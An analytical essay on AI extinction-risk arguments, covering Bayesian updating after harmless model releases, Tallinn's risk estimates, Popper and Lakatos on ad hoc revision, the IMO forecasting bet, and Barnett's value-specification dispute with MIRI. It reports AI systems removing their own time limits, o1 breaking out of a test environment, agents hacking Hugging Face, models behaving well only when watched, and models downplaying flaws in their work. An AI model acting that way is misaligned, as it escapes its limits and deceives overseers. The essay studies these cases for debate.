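Anthropic did not say the danger had decreased. It still thinks that AIs able to replace its research staff would call for protection against the strongest state attackers, and it says that one company may not be able to provide this. The companies' promises are therefore poor evidence that people who fear AI keep changing what they fear, and better evidence that a company can set a danger level in advance and still change how it will respond when AI reaches that level.

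### OpenAI's proposal for a limit that moves

In early December 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each agreed level. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than risk losing control of humanity's future.

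The limits would be designed to rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Companies would have to demonstrate better safeguards before each increase, and a harmless release would not be enough.

OpenAI wants to set the levels partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and gives a single number. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

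## What a harmless new model shows about the next one

Someone who doesn't know which level of ability is dangerous has to raise her estimate after every harmless model, and can do so honestly. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that no level is dangerous, and spreads the other 50% evenly over the next six levels. Each level then has a one-in-twelve chance (about 8.3%) of being the one where danger begins. If danger begins at one of the six, it is as likely to be in the first three as in the last three, so her median estimate is 3.5.

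Two levels then pass without harm. Each of the other four keeps its one twelfth, and the possibility of no danger keeps its six twelfths. These add up to ten twelfths, so she divides everything by that to make her probabilities sum to one. Her total risk falls from 50% to 40%, and her median moves from 3.5 to 4.5. The risk at the very next level rises from 8.3% to 10%, because the danger has fewer places left to be. After n harmless levels, for n up to five:

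total risk = (6 − n) / (12 − n)

risk at the next level = 1 / (12 − n)

| Harmless levels so far | Median dangerous level | Total risk | Risk at the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 50% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 5.5 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 6 | 14% | 14% |
| 6 | None left | 0% | 0% |

From outside, she looks a lot like the person critics complain about, because she keeps moving the danger forward and gets more nervous about the next model after each harmless one. But her estimate of the total risk falls every time, and after six harmless levels she has to admit that there was no danger in the range she named.

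An evasive person would respond to the same two harmless levels by spreading a fresh 50% over levels three to eight, adding two levels at the far end only to keep his total from falling. An unchanged total doesn't prove evasion, because other evidence may have pushed it back up. In an online discussion in 2023, one participant said their estimate had risen because programmers had turned chatbots into goal-seeking agents almost immediately, and because powerful models had turned out to be cheap to run. Others can dispute that reasoning, but it does give evidence for the change. A total that never falls is suspicious when no such evidence explains it.

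The result also depends heavily on the 50% she gave to "no danger". If she had been certain that one of the six levels was dangerous, two harmless levels would have left 25% on each of the other four, and her total would still be 100%. If she were certain that some level was dangerous but didn't limit herself to six, no run of harmless models could lower her total. She wouldn't be breaking any rule of reasoning, but her certainty would have to come from something other than the record of models.

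### How much a failed warning should cost

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends repeated warnings with a hypothetical case. A doctor tells a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug because nobody knows if it's safe. The patient takes it and is fine, and the same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that the doctor's warning, "this might be the dangerous dose," was never a failed prediction.

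He puts numbers on this with an example from the war in Ukraine. Two theories start out equally likely. In the first, each new Western weapon carries a 2% chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon, and in the second the chance is zero. After three weapons and no nuclear attack, the probability of the first theory has fallen only from 50% to 48.5%, since 0.98³ is about 0.94 and 0.94/1.94 is about 0.485.

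A warning that names a high probability should lose credibility much faster than one that names a low probability. Alexander imagines Penny Panic, who warns before every election that the winner will become a dictator. If Penny puts the chance at 90%, you think it negligible, and you trust her judgement as much as your own, your estimate might start at 45%. After three terms without a dictatorship, it should fall to about 0.09%. If she had said 2%, your estimate would hardly have changed.

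A reader replied on Astral Codex Ten that examples of this kind assume the point in dispute. Every drug is toxic at some dose, so the doctor's patient was sure to reach a lethal one if the dose kept rising. Critics and proponents disagree about whether AI becomes lethal at any level of capability. Alexander claims less than the reader suggests. He says only that it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. That is surely right, and AI has already become very good at finding flaws in important software. But an AI can have these abilities without taking over, so his argument supports testing every new model but gives little reason to keep the total risk of extinction near 100%.

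### Tallinn's range since GPT-4

Jaan Tallinn's 1 to 50% for each tenfold rise in training compute is one of the few estimates precise enough for this arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The second number is about 24 times the first, which makes 1.4 tenfold steps. If each step carries a risk r, the chance of surviving k steps is

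(1 − r)^k

so the world would have survived 1.4 steps with a probability of 0.99 at 1% per step, 0.90 at 7% and 0.38 at 50%.

Companies now publish little about compute, and unofficial estimates are higher. A commenter under *My picture of the present in AI* estimated about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud. This assumes chips that could together do 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for three months. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives the same figure for a model that is "probably Mythos 5". That would be 1.8 steps since GPT-4.

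Counting generations by name gives two steps, GPT-5 and GPT-6.

| How one counts | Steps since GPT-4 | Survival at 1% a step | At 7% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, largest published estimate | 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Compute, unofficial estimate | 1.8 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Version names | 2 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

Model names are a poor substitute for Tallinn's unit. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, which used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4. By Tallinn's count, GPT-5 was less than half a step beyond GPT-4. OpenAI's recently published perplexity figures, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, show little change in the first stage of training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and then a huge leap to GPT-6.2. Most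 of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later stages of training and from step-by-step reasoning.

Compute isn't a reliable measure of ability either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 didn't seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. If danger comes from ability, Tallinn's unit may not reflect much of what happened between 2023 and 2026.

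Survival since GPT-4 is modest evidence against the top of Tallinn's range. It favours a 1% risk over a 50% risk by about 2.6 to 1 on the published figures, and by about 4 to 1 on the count by names. It barely helps distinguish a 1% risk from a 7% risk. To favour 1% over 7% by just 2 to 1, the world would need to survive about eleven tenfold steps in compute. Tallinn thought only five or six more were possible, so waiting to see whether people survive won't settle that question.

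Someone who gave equal weight in April 2023 to risks of 1%, 7% and 50% for the next step would have had an average estimate of about 19%. After 1.4 harmless steps, that average should be about 12%.

Tallinn remarked that after five or six more steps we would be "more likely dead than not". A constant 7% risk per step gives only about a 35% chance of death over six steps. To exceed 50%, the risk per step would have to be about 11% over six steps, or 13% over five. But if 1%, 7% and 50% get equal weight again, the chance of dying within six steps is about 47%. So his remark slightly exaggerated his own view, though it would have been correct if the risk grew with each step.

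### Why survival says so little

A person who set odds of extinction before a model's release and is alive afterwards can fairly revise them. One objection is that survival isn't evidence, because only survivors can look back, and they will find an unbroken run of survivals however risky the releases were. The philosopher John Leslie answered a similar argument with a story about a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. He would be dead if they hadn't missed, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Even so, nobody can calculate a failure rate for extinction from past cases, as engineers do for plane crashes, because the record can contain no failures.

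There is a bigger problem, which would remain even if someone could watch from outside. A takeover requires an AI to try and also to succeed:

chance of takeover = chance that it tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

A weak model would almost certainly fail if it tried to kill everyone, so the fact that people are still here is little evidence about whether it would try. Suppose a model that tried would succeed one time in a thousand. The world would survive with probability 0.99999 if there were a 1% chance of the model trying, and 0.9991 if there were a 90% chance. This is why both sides could expect GPT-4 to be harmless, and why its harmlessness is such weak evidence about the next model.

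Partial failures are better evidence because they bear directly on whether models act against instructions, and people survive to study them. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but GPT-6 Astra kept to its authorised target in OpenAI's own test. Claude Mythos Preview misbehaved less often than earlier models, but with worse consequences. In the formula, the chance of trying may be falling while the chance of success rises, so their product could rise or fall.

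Abrupt changes make it harder still to project from one model to the next. Nathan Labenz gave Tallinn an example on The Cognitive Revolution. Researchers had asked language models whether someone who lost a good bet through bad luck had been right to take it. Bigger models were more likely to get this wrong, up to GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 got almost every question right. Nobody would have predicted this from the overall training curve, which is smooth. The surprise was pleasant, but anyone who had extended the trend to the next model would have been completely wrong.

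### Ad hoc revision

Karl Popper held that scientists should expose their theories to refutation, but he knew that a determined person can save any theory by adding an assumption. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he proposed accepting an added assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test. An ad hoc revision makes the theory harder to test, because it explains away the awkward result and predicts nothing else.

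In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun, to explain Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades and never found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit without it. Both proposals were reasonable when Le Verrier made them because astronomers could check them with telescopes. Insisting after the failed searches that Vulcan was too hard to see would have been ad hoc.

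Imre Lakatos, who built on Popper's work, thought we should judge research programmes over time rather than single theories at a single moment. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters won't give up and a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when results go against them. Adjusting the belt is normal. A programme is progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain facts that were already known. Lakatos also thought that degenerating programmes can recover, so a scientist may reasonably stay with one, provided that he doesn't hide its poor record.

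By these standards, the woman with six levels hasn't revised her theory, because she stated her probabilities at the start and then applied the arithmetic. The man who added levels seven and eight did revise his, and the change was ad hoc because it added no new predictions and only extended the time before the theory could be proved wrong.

The proponents' central claims are that a misaligned AI able to defeat humanity would do it, and that present training can't be relied on to prevent misalignment. They use several other assumptions to reconcile these claims with the good behaviour of existing models. One is that these models are too weak to gain by rebelling. That idea is older than ChatGPT, but it doesn't lead to any new predictions about weak models. Another is that models behave well partly because they can tell when people are testing them. This implies that behaviour will get worse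 when a model believes nobody is watching, a condition researchers can try to create. Critics are right to ask for more assumptions that lead to testable predictions.

Critics also complain that worried people don't change their minds. In *Against Doom and Pause AI*, segyges writes that as the landscape has changed, "team doom has, seemingly, not changed any of its opinions". Lakatos would expect a research programme's hard core, its central claims, to stay the same. The complaint has more force against an unchanged probability of doom, because harmless models are weak evidence that should have lowered it a little, unless other evidence raised it.

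In 2023, Tallinn thought that people were beginning to see a cliff through the fog, but that it might be a mirage, in which case progress would level out and researchers would need new methods. Progress hadn't levelled out by November 2026, which supports his view, but only on how fast AI would improve.

### The Olympiad forecasts

The best-known forecasting contest among proponents has the same limit. In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about how AI progress would go and looked for a disagreement that would be settled soon. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the best school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal between 2022 and 2025 below 8%. Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%.

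Christiano also wrote in advance that if an AI won gold, he would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his chance of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, so an observer who had trusted the two men equally would now trust him twice as much as Christiano, because his 16% forecast was twice Christiano's 8%. If no AI won, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was not much more than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano added that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, so observers could reasonably change their minds by less.

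*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) reports that Google's model got the same score on the same five problems. There was some argument over terms, because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest. Christiano had asked for the stricter reading in his comments on the betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, and he later confirmed that the answer was yes.

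Yudkowsky deserves a little credit, though he too had thought a gold medal was unlikely. Both models failed on the sixth and hardest problem, so Christiano's other forecast held up, and he had said beforehand that he would update less in that case. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* adds that the five solved problems were easy to medium by Olympiad standards, and that the sixth was one of the three hardest since 2000. The result therefore showed better reliability more than new ability.

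Yudkowsky's forecast doesn't support his views on extinction, because he and Christiano disagreed about the speed and smoothness of progress, and both take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had offered other tests, including whether the world economy would double over a four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on that one, but struggled to find terms that would pay out before it was too late. In the same exchange, he said that worldviews don't usually get "falsified so much as modestly undermined", which is close to Lakatos's view.

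### Sceptics who move their own lines

Alexander made the opposite charge in 2024, in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, which lists tests that people once thought only a truly intelligent machine could pass. Alan Turing suggested holding a conversation like a human's. In the 1970s some scientists suggested beating people at chess, and the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. In the 2010s the test was the Winograd schema, which asks what a pronoun refers to in an ambiguous sentence, until a language model passed it easily. Each time, people decided the test had been a bad one.

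Alexander thinks the same thing has happened with danger. In 2010, he writes, anyone could have said that a dangerous AI would lie to users, do things its makers never intended, edit its own code to gain power, or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI had done all of these, and hardly anybody was frightened. A system that the Japanese company Sakana built to write scientific papers edited its own code to remove a time limit. In a hacking test, OpenAI's o1 had to retrieve a protected file, but the testers had set up the test wrongly and the file wasn't available. The model got into a part of the computer that it shouldn't have been able to reach and started a new copy of the test environment with the file in it. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, but also said that it showed elements of power seeking.

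Popper's rule separates good excuses from bad ones. After Deep Blue, sceptics said that a machine can win at chess by searching through huge numbers of moves without understanding anything else. This implied that Deep Blue's method wouldn't produce a machine that could talk, and it didn't. When a language model passed the Winograd test, some scientists suspected that its training data had included the questions. This was a fair suspicion, and anyone could check it by writing new sentences. But once models could handle pronouns in general, nobody proposed a better test of the same ability. People stopped thinking that it mattered, which is closer to ad hoc revision.

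The excuses about danger are respectable by the same rule. The programmer Jimmy Koppel examined Sakana's system and found that it worked by showing a language model an error message and asking for a fix. The error was that time had run out, so the model removed the time limit. If he's right, the behaviour should disappear when nobody asks the model to fix that error. Alexander himself says that o1's testers told a hacking AI to hack and gave it a badly protected computer. The break-in at Hugging Face also happened during a hacking test, so part of that explanation applies there too, but it explains less because the computers belonged to another company.

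Alexander offers three reasons why people stay unimpressed when AI passes tests, and accepts all of them. Imitating intelligence without having it may be easier than people thought. People may be too proud to call a machine intelligent. The reason he finds most likely is that intelligence may always turn out to consist of parts that don't look intelligent once somebody understands them. He concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it", and he can't quite call this attitude wrong, since a chatbot that invents a journal reference isn't turning evil.

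But a sceptic can be evasive in the same way as the man who kept adding levels. If she once said that an ability was decades away, and it arrived in five years, she should think the next ones are closer too. If her estimate of the danger never rises, whatever AI learns to do, she owes the same explanation as a proponent whose estimate never falls. She could avoid that suspicion by saying now what would alarm her. If she had written in 2024 that she would worry if AI agents broke into an outside company's computers without being told to, she would have had to start worrying in July 2026.

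## Barnett's argument that GPT-4 made value specification look easier

Barnett's October 2023 post on value specification depends on his reading of MIRI's older texts. He argued that MIRI's writers had once expected it to be hard both to supply an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does and to make an AI care about maximising that function. He thought GPT-4 had gone a long way towards the first task, so they should now expect alignment to be somewhat easier than they had said.

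A function of this kind takes an outcome and returns a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Researchers call it a utility function when an agent chooses its actions by it. If U is the function, and E[U | a] is the average score the agent expects from taking action a, the agent looks for

the action a that makes E[U | a] as large as possible

Let V be what people really value. The agent can do harm because U differs from V, or because training produced an agent that doesn't pursue U at all. Barnett compares this to giving instructions to a person, who may fail you because you left something out or because he doesn't want to obey. Barnett says MIRI's writers expected both kinds of failure, and their texts from 2007 to 2017 are the evidence for and against his argument.

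### The burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome happens. The owner can also score outcomes by setting how likely a reset is after each one, and these settings act as a utility function. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine spits out money, and the chance of a reset is 99.999999% after $10 and 99.99999% after $100. Time then moves on once in a hundred million tries after $10 and once in ten million after $100, so the pump makes $100 ten times more likely, relative to $10, than it would otherwise be.

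Now your mother is inside a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. The pump doesn't accept English, so you show it her photograph and tell it to favour outcomes where she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. You could keep adding conditions forever, because you also care about her health, her state of mind and, to a lesser degree, the family dog's life. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

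The pump has no mind that could misunderstand its owner or refuse to obey, so the only difficulty is specifying the wish. That makes the story good evidence for Barnett. But Yudkowsky also writes that the only safe genie is one that shares all your criteria for judging. Such a genie acts on those criteria, so he wanted more than a judge that people could consult. In May 2024 he added a preface saying that the story isn't about an AI, and that its point is how much information human values contain, which matters for what a superintelligence would have to want.

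Other people who retold the story also took it as a lesson about specification. *value is complex and fragile*, an introduction for general readers, compares an advanced AI to the Outcome Pump and warns that a mind which didn't evolve with us "wouldn't know what not to do". Anyone asking it for a cake would have to rule out squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas. A reader could easily conclude that advanced AI would lack common sense, a stronger claim than the one Barnett attributes to MIRI. Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), a cartoon released eight days before Barnett's post, uses the story to explain why specifying human values to a powerful optimiser is so hard. These retellings are weak evidence of what Yudkowsky meant in 2007, but they show that Barnett's reading was common.

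### The genie that knows

Bensinger's "The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care", from September 2013, answers people who thought a superintelligence would be safe if its makers simply told it to be friendly. One of them, Richard Loosemore, had argued that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be too confused to threaten anyone. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would know what people meant, but he worried about the first version of the AI, which he called the seed. Programmers have to give the seed its goals before they or it understand human values well. If those goals are slightly wrong, the AI will keep them as it becomes smarter, because nothing in them gives it a reason to change. The programmers can't ask the superintelligence how to write the seed, because the superintelligence doesn't exist yet.

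*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* treats Bensinger's essay as a worry about specification, and on this point Barnett is right. The essay's title suggests an AI that receives the right goal and ignores it, but Bensinger's genie cares a great deal about the goal its programmers wrote and not about what they intended. Bensinger writes that the programmer's "imperfect understanding remains the causal basis of the fully-grown superintelligence's actions".

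Barnett could have made more of another passage that supports his argument. Bensinger considered three ways to make an AI friendly: teach it to follow the real meaning of instructions, teach it to work out people's preferences, or write the preferences in by hand. He thought that programming a machine to fully understand "Be Friendly!" looked at least as hard as programming friendliness directly. Language models have made the first approach look much less remote than it did in 2013. Nobody fully understands the phrase, including the models, but they understand it well enough to be useful without being superintelligent.

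The essay also contains the argument that proponents make now. In its summary, Bensinger asks programmers to make the AI "already care" about the safety of its future self, and he says that no discovery about human values will change an AI that doesn't care about them from the start. The essay's title distinguished knowing from caring ten years before GPT-4, which is evidence against the claim that MIRI invented the distinction after the model came out. Barnett doesn't make that claim.

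### From the strawberry to the cauldron

The best single sentence for Barnett's argument comes from a 2016 paper by Soares on value learning, the attempt to have an AI learn from data what people value. Soares wrote, "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In other words, even with a good model of a human, it would still be hard to get the person's preferences out of it. Barnett thinks GPT-4 is already fairly good at this.

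In *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford on 5 May 2016, Yudkowsky (2016) asked whether his audience could get an arbitrarily powerful agent to move one strawberry onto a plate safely, supposing they could formally specify its preferences. The question lets them give the agent any preferences they like, so the remaining difficulty is knowing which ones to write. Barnett also cites a fable from the talk about programmers who write the wrong utility function, with disastrous results. Yudkowsky told it right after asking why anyone should expect alignment to be hard.

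Much of the talk was about problems other than value specification. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an abridged transcript, lists three: building agents that have little effect on the world, agents that people can suspend, and agents whose goals stay the same while they modify themselves. All three could remain unsolved even if an AI judged right and wrong as well as a person does. According to *Why is AI alignment a hard problem?*, a summary of the talk, Yudkowsky also compared alignment to rocket science, an early form of his argument that methods that work on weak AIs may fail on powerful ones. GPT-4 was too weak to test that argument.

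MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett dates to 2017, describes an AI that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping people for experiments. It calls writing out the operators' full intentions "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". This helps Barnett's case, since it clearly states that specification by hand is hard. But the same passage warns that an AI clever enough to work out the intended goals would still need a reason to pursue them, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraception anyway.

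MIRI's agenda also suggests that agents might get round this problem by learning values from data. In the same way, nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in photographs, but a program can learn to recognise them from examples. GPT-4 learned about human values from data, so the broad method was one that MIRI had recommended. The method's success could still have surprised MIRI, because OpenAI did not first have to solve the theoretical problems that MIRI thought value learning would raise.

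In his 2017 talk at Google, Soares used Mickey Mouse's broom from the film *Fantasia* as an example. Mickey enchants the broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. He said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out many things Mickey cared about.

The broom's behaviour makes more sense if it scores 1 when the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. After fetching what looks like enough buckets, it may be 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full. Another bucket might raise that to 99.99%, which increases its expected score by 0.0009. Its score doesn't drop when the floor gets wet, so it fetches the bucket even for this tiny gain. A fix would have to state how much Mickey minds a wet floor, and do the same for everything else another bucket might damage.

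Soares then said the critical work lay mostly in "designing an effective value learning process", and in making sure that the part of the AI that picks actions is correctly connected to the result. No other passage separates Barnett's two tasks so clearly. Soares also gave advice that fits today's chatbots rather well. He said developers should begin with limited goals and not try to settle all of morality at the outset, and that the better the learning process, the more they could rely on the AI to figure out what people want.

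### Why Barnett wanted answers people can read

Barnett's evidence about GPT-4 came from ordinary use. The model usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions, and it did what users intended when their literal words implied something else. He ran no experiment and reported no error rate, and he concluded only that GPT-4 was "probably on a path towards an adequate solution". He also made a checkable prediction, as critics want proponents to do, by offering to bet against anyone who thought near-future AIs would be much less reliable than people at telling good outcomes from bad ones.

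He separated this ability from understanding. An AI could understand human values perfectly and still be useless as a judge, because it could lie or refuse to answer. GPT-4 answers when asked, and people can read its answers. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor that also handled pictures and other media whether an outcome was good or bad, and treat its answer as an adequate "human value function".

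In 2024 he explained why this would also make the second task easier. Suppose that a full description of human values takes N bits, a bit being one yes-or-no choice. The chance of hitting that description by luck is

1 / 2^N

For N = 100, which is surely far too small, the chance is already less than one in 10³⁰. Proponents use this complexity to argue that an AI is very unlikely to end up with human values unless its makers know how to put them there. But if a working judge already exists, the makers can aim for an AI that maximises whatever the judge returns. That goal is short to describe, however complicated the judge is. A reader summed up the proposal as a line of code telling the AI to call GPT and ask what's good, and Barnett accepted the summary.

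An AI's makers would still need a way to give it even a short goal of their choosing, and Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to do this. Barnett had said from the start that his argument left this problem open.

A more central weakness in Barnett's argument is that an AI that might lie about values doesn't become honest by answering in plain English. Barnett trusted GPT-4's answers because they agreed with what sensible people think, which is a good check as long as people can judge the answers themselves. The check fails on plans too complicated for people to assess, where an AI's judgment would be most valuable. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* finds that later models tend to play down problems in their own work, especially on tasks that are hard to check.

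### An ordinary person's judgement

By "adequate", Barnett meant "about as good as humans". He expected somebody to object that avoiding a catastrophe takes much better moral judgement than humans have, and he thought this objection was unreasonable and inconsistent with the old essays. In the story of the burning building, Yudkowsky says that a finite message could describe "all the judgments you would make". The wish has to capture the reader's own judgements, not those of some wiser being.

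Yudkowsky did describe a higher ideal elsewhere, coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Barnett took it as a hope for a world in which everything else about alignment had gone right. As support, he cited *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky denies asking for perfection and says current methods can't deliver even an AI that probably won't kill literally everyone.

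That quotation is weaker support than it looks. Yudkowsky was lowering his demands on the outcome, and a modest outcome might still need a very accurate judge. Barnett mentions the reason, a difficulty that MIRI's writers called edge instantiation. A powerful optimiser tends to find extreme cases, where a function that is nearly right goes badly wrong. Suppose one in every 100,000 plans is terrible but gets top marks from the judge by mistake. Someone who asks about a single plan will almost never be misled. An optimiser that submits ten million plans to the same judge will find about a hundred of these mistakes, and if they score higher than the good plans, it will choose one of them. A human-level judge may therefore be good enough for an assistant but not for Barnett's hypothetical proposal to hook the function up to a "generic function maximizer".

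Barnett has the stronger argument on the essay's own examples. Anybody would reject a rescue plan that blew up the building, and so would GPT-4. But Yudkowsky also mentioned genies clever enough to do something "that neither you nor I would think of", and a person who couldn't have thought of a plan may not see what is wrong with it.

MIRI's writers also had a different input in mind. A page on Arbital, a site where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas about alignment, describes the ideal as a function that takes "a complete but purely physical description of the universe" and returns its value. GPT-4 takes text that somebody has written. If the writer forgets to mention the dog, the model may approve a plan that kills it. The wisher made the same mistake with the Outcome Pump. Barnett acknowledged that GPT-4's judgements came "in a text format" and expected later models to cover more. A good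 model can also respond with a question about the dog, which the Outcome Pump could not do.

### The 2024 restatement and the cleaning robot

A year after the post, Barnett stood by its content but regretted his careless language, because so many readers had taken him to mean that MIRI expected AIs not to understand people. He also thought he should not have framed his reply in MIRI's terms. His new version began with a belief he considered common among people who wrote about AI safety around 2015, particularly on LessWrong. They expected developers to give a general AI a specific goal, perhaps as a formula in a programming language or an English sentence such as "make as many paperclips as you can". The goal would be subtly wrong, and the AI would cause a disaster by following it exactly.

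Language models mostly don't behave like this. If you ask one for help selling paperclips, it does roughly what you had in mind. Barnett stressed that his point was about what the models do, and that nobody had expected superintelligences to be bad at English. He concluded that the old worry about rigid, literal obedience was misguided for current language models.

The restatement is easier to defend than the post because it describes a mood in a community and doesn't depend on close readings of three people. Barnett argued in the post only that GPT-4 could serve as a judge, whereas the claim in the restatement is that models usually act as users intend. That has some bearing on whether models care about what people want, as well as whether they understand it. If models still act this way when they are much more capable and nobody is checking, that will answer a good part of the proponents'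 worry. But the evidence would have to come from how models behave in difficult conditions, because sensible answers to moral questions would no longer be enough.

In a separate discussion, Barnett described a case that would test whether people revise their views, taken from a 2019 blog post about household robots by the AI researchers Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov. They warned that a robot trained by trial and reward is indifferent to anything its designers left out of the reward, so a robot told to clean a room might break things while cleaning. The problem they described was a wrong reward, as with Mickey's broom, and they said explicitly that they were not discussing what happens when a robot meets unfamiliar conditions.

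Barnett imagined that somebody builds a robot between 2024 and 2029 that cleans a room well and in reasonable time, breaks no vases, respects every basic moral norm you can think of, and lets you switch it off whenever you want. He thought it would be natural to conclude that a substantial part of the problem, as the 2019 post described it, had been solved. He predicted that many people on LessWrong would instead say they had never thought this was the hard part. He asked why, in that case, almost nobody had said at the time that the problem was trivial for robots at or below human ability.

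Barnett's question is fair, and his example is concrete. A robot that met his description would be progress on the problem in the 2019 post, but it would be poor evidence against MIRI, since neither author was writing for MIRI. Shah replied that when he entered the field in 2017 he thought the problem was to construct a utility function, and that this was "clearly wrong" in hindsight. His admission supports Barnett's account of what many researchers believed, though Shah also said that he had never largely agreed with LessWrong.

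### How much weight MIRI put on specification

Barnett suggested that the old texts and the new replies differ because MIRI's writers may have expected machines to understand ordinary language only just before they reached general intelligence, too late to use that understanding for alignment. In that case it made sense to worry about writing the function without such help. Bensinger has since said that he and Yudkowsky did not predict GPT-4's skill with language so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI. In 2010, Yudkowsky applauded a commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Other readers objected that the remark was about how quickly one ability would follow the other, not about alignment. That seems the better reading, but it still implies the order of events Barnett describes.

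Barnett's claim that MIRI's writers thought specification was hard is well supported, since they said so in 2007, 2013, 2016 and 2017. How much of the whole difficulty they thought it made up is less clear, and the size of the update he asks for depends on this. Soares has written that he had "long said" most of the problem was pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, and that choosing what to point it at was the smaller part. Barnett's sketch of MIRI's position puts these shares at about 99% and 1%, which would mean that even a complete solution to specification removed only about a hundredth of the difficulty. But Soares gave no such proportions in his 2017 talk. When he described the critical work there, he named the value learning process first and the connection to the AI's choices second, and nothing in the passages Barnett quotes suggests he thought the first was only a hundredth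 of the job.

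## How Yudkowsky, Bensinger and others answered Barnett

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all replied to Barnett in the comments under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, and all three thought he had misunderstood them. The discussion mixed two disputes. One was about what MIRI's writers, before chatbots existed, had expected to be hard. The other was about whether an AI that gives sensible moral answers makes it any easier to build a much more capable AI that is safe. Commenters often switched between the two without noticing.

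### Predictions and preferences

Yudkowsky wrote that he had never since 1996 expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting something as simple as which answers people would approve of. He distinguished between an AI's predictions and its preferences, that is, between knowing what people value and caring about it. He said MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about getting human values into an AI's preferences, never into its predictions.

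He also thought Barnett had missed a step in the argument about complexity. The old essays didn't mean that wishes are complex and therefore hard for an AI to predict. They meant that nobody has a dependable way to put a chosen goal into an AI's preferences, and that complex values make this worse because there is more to put in. As an illustration, imagine a method that gets each bit of a goal right 99% of the time, where one wrong bit spoils the whole. A goal of n bits then comes out right with probability

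0.99^n

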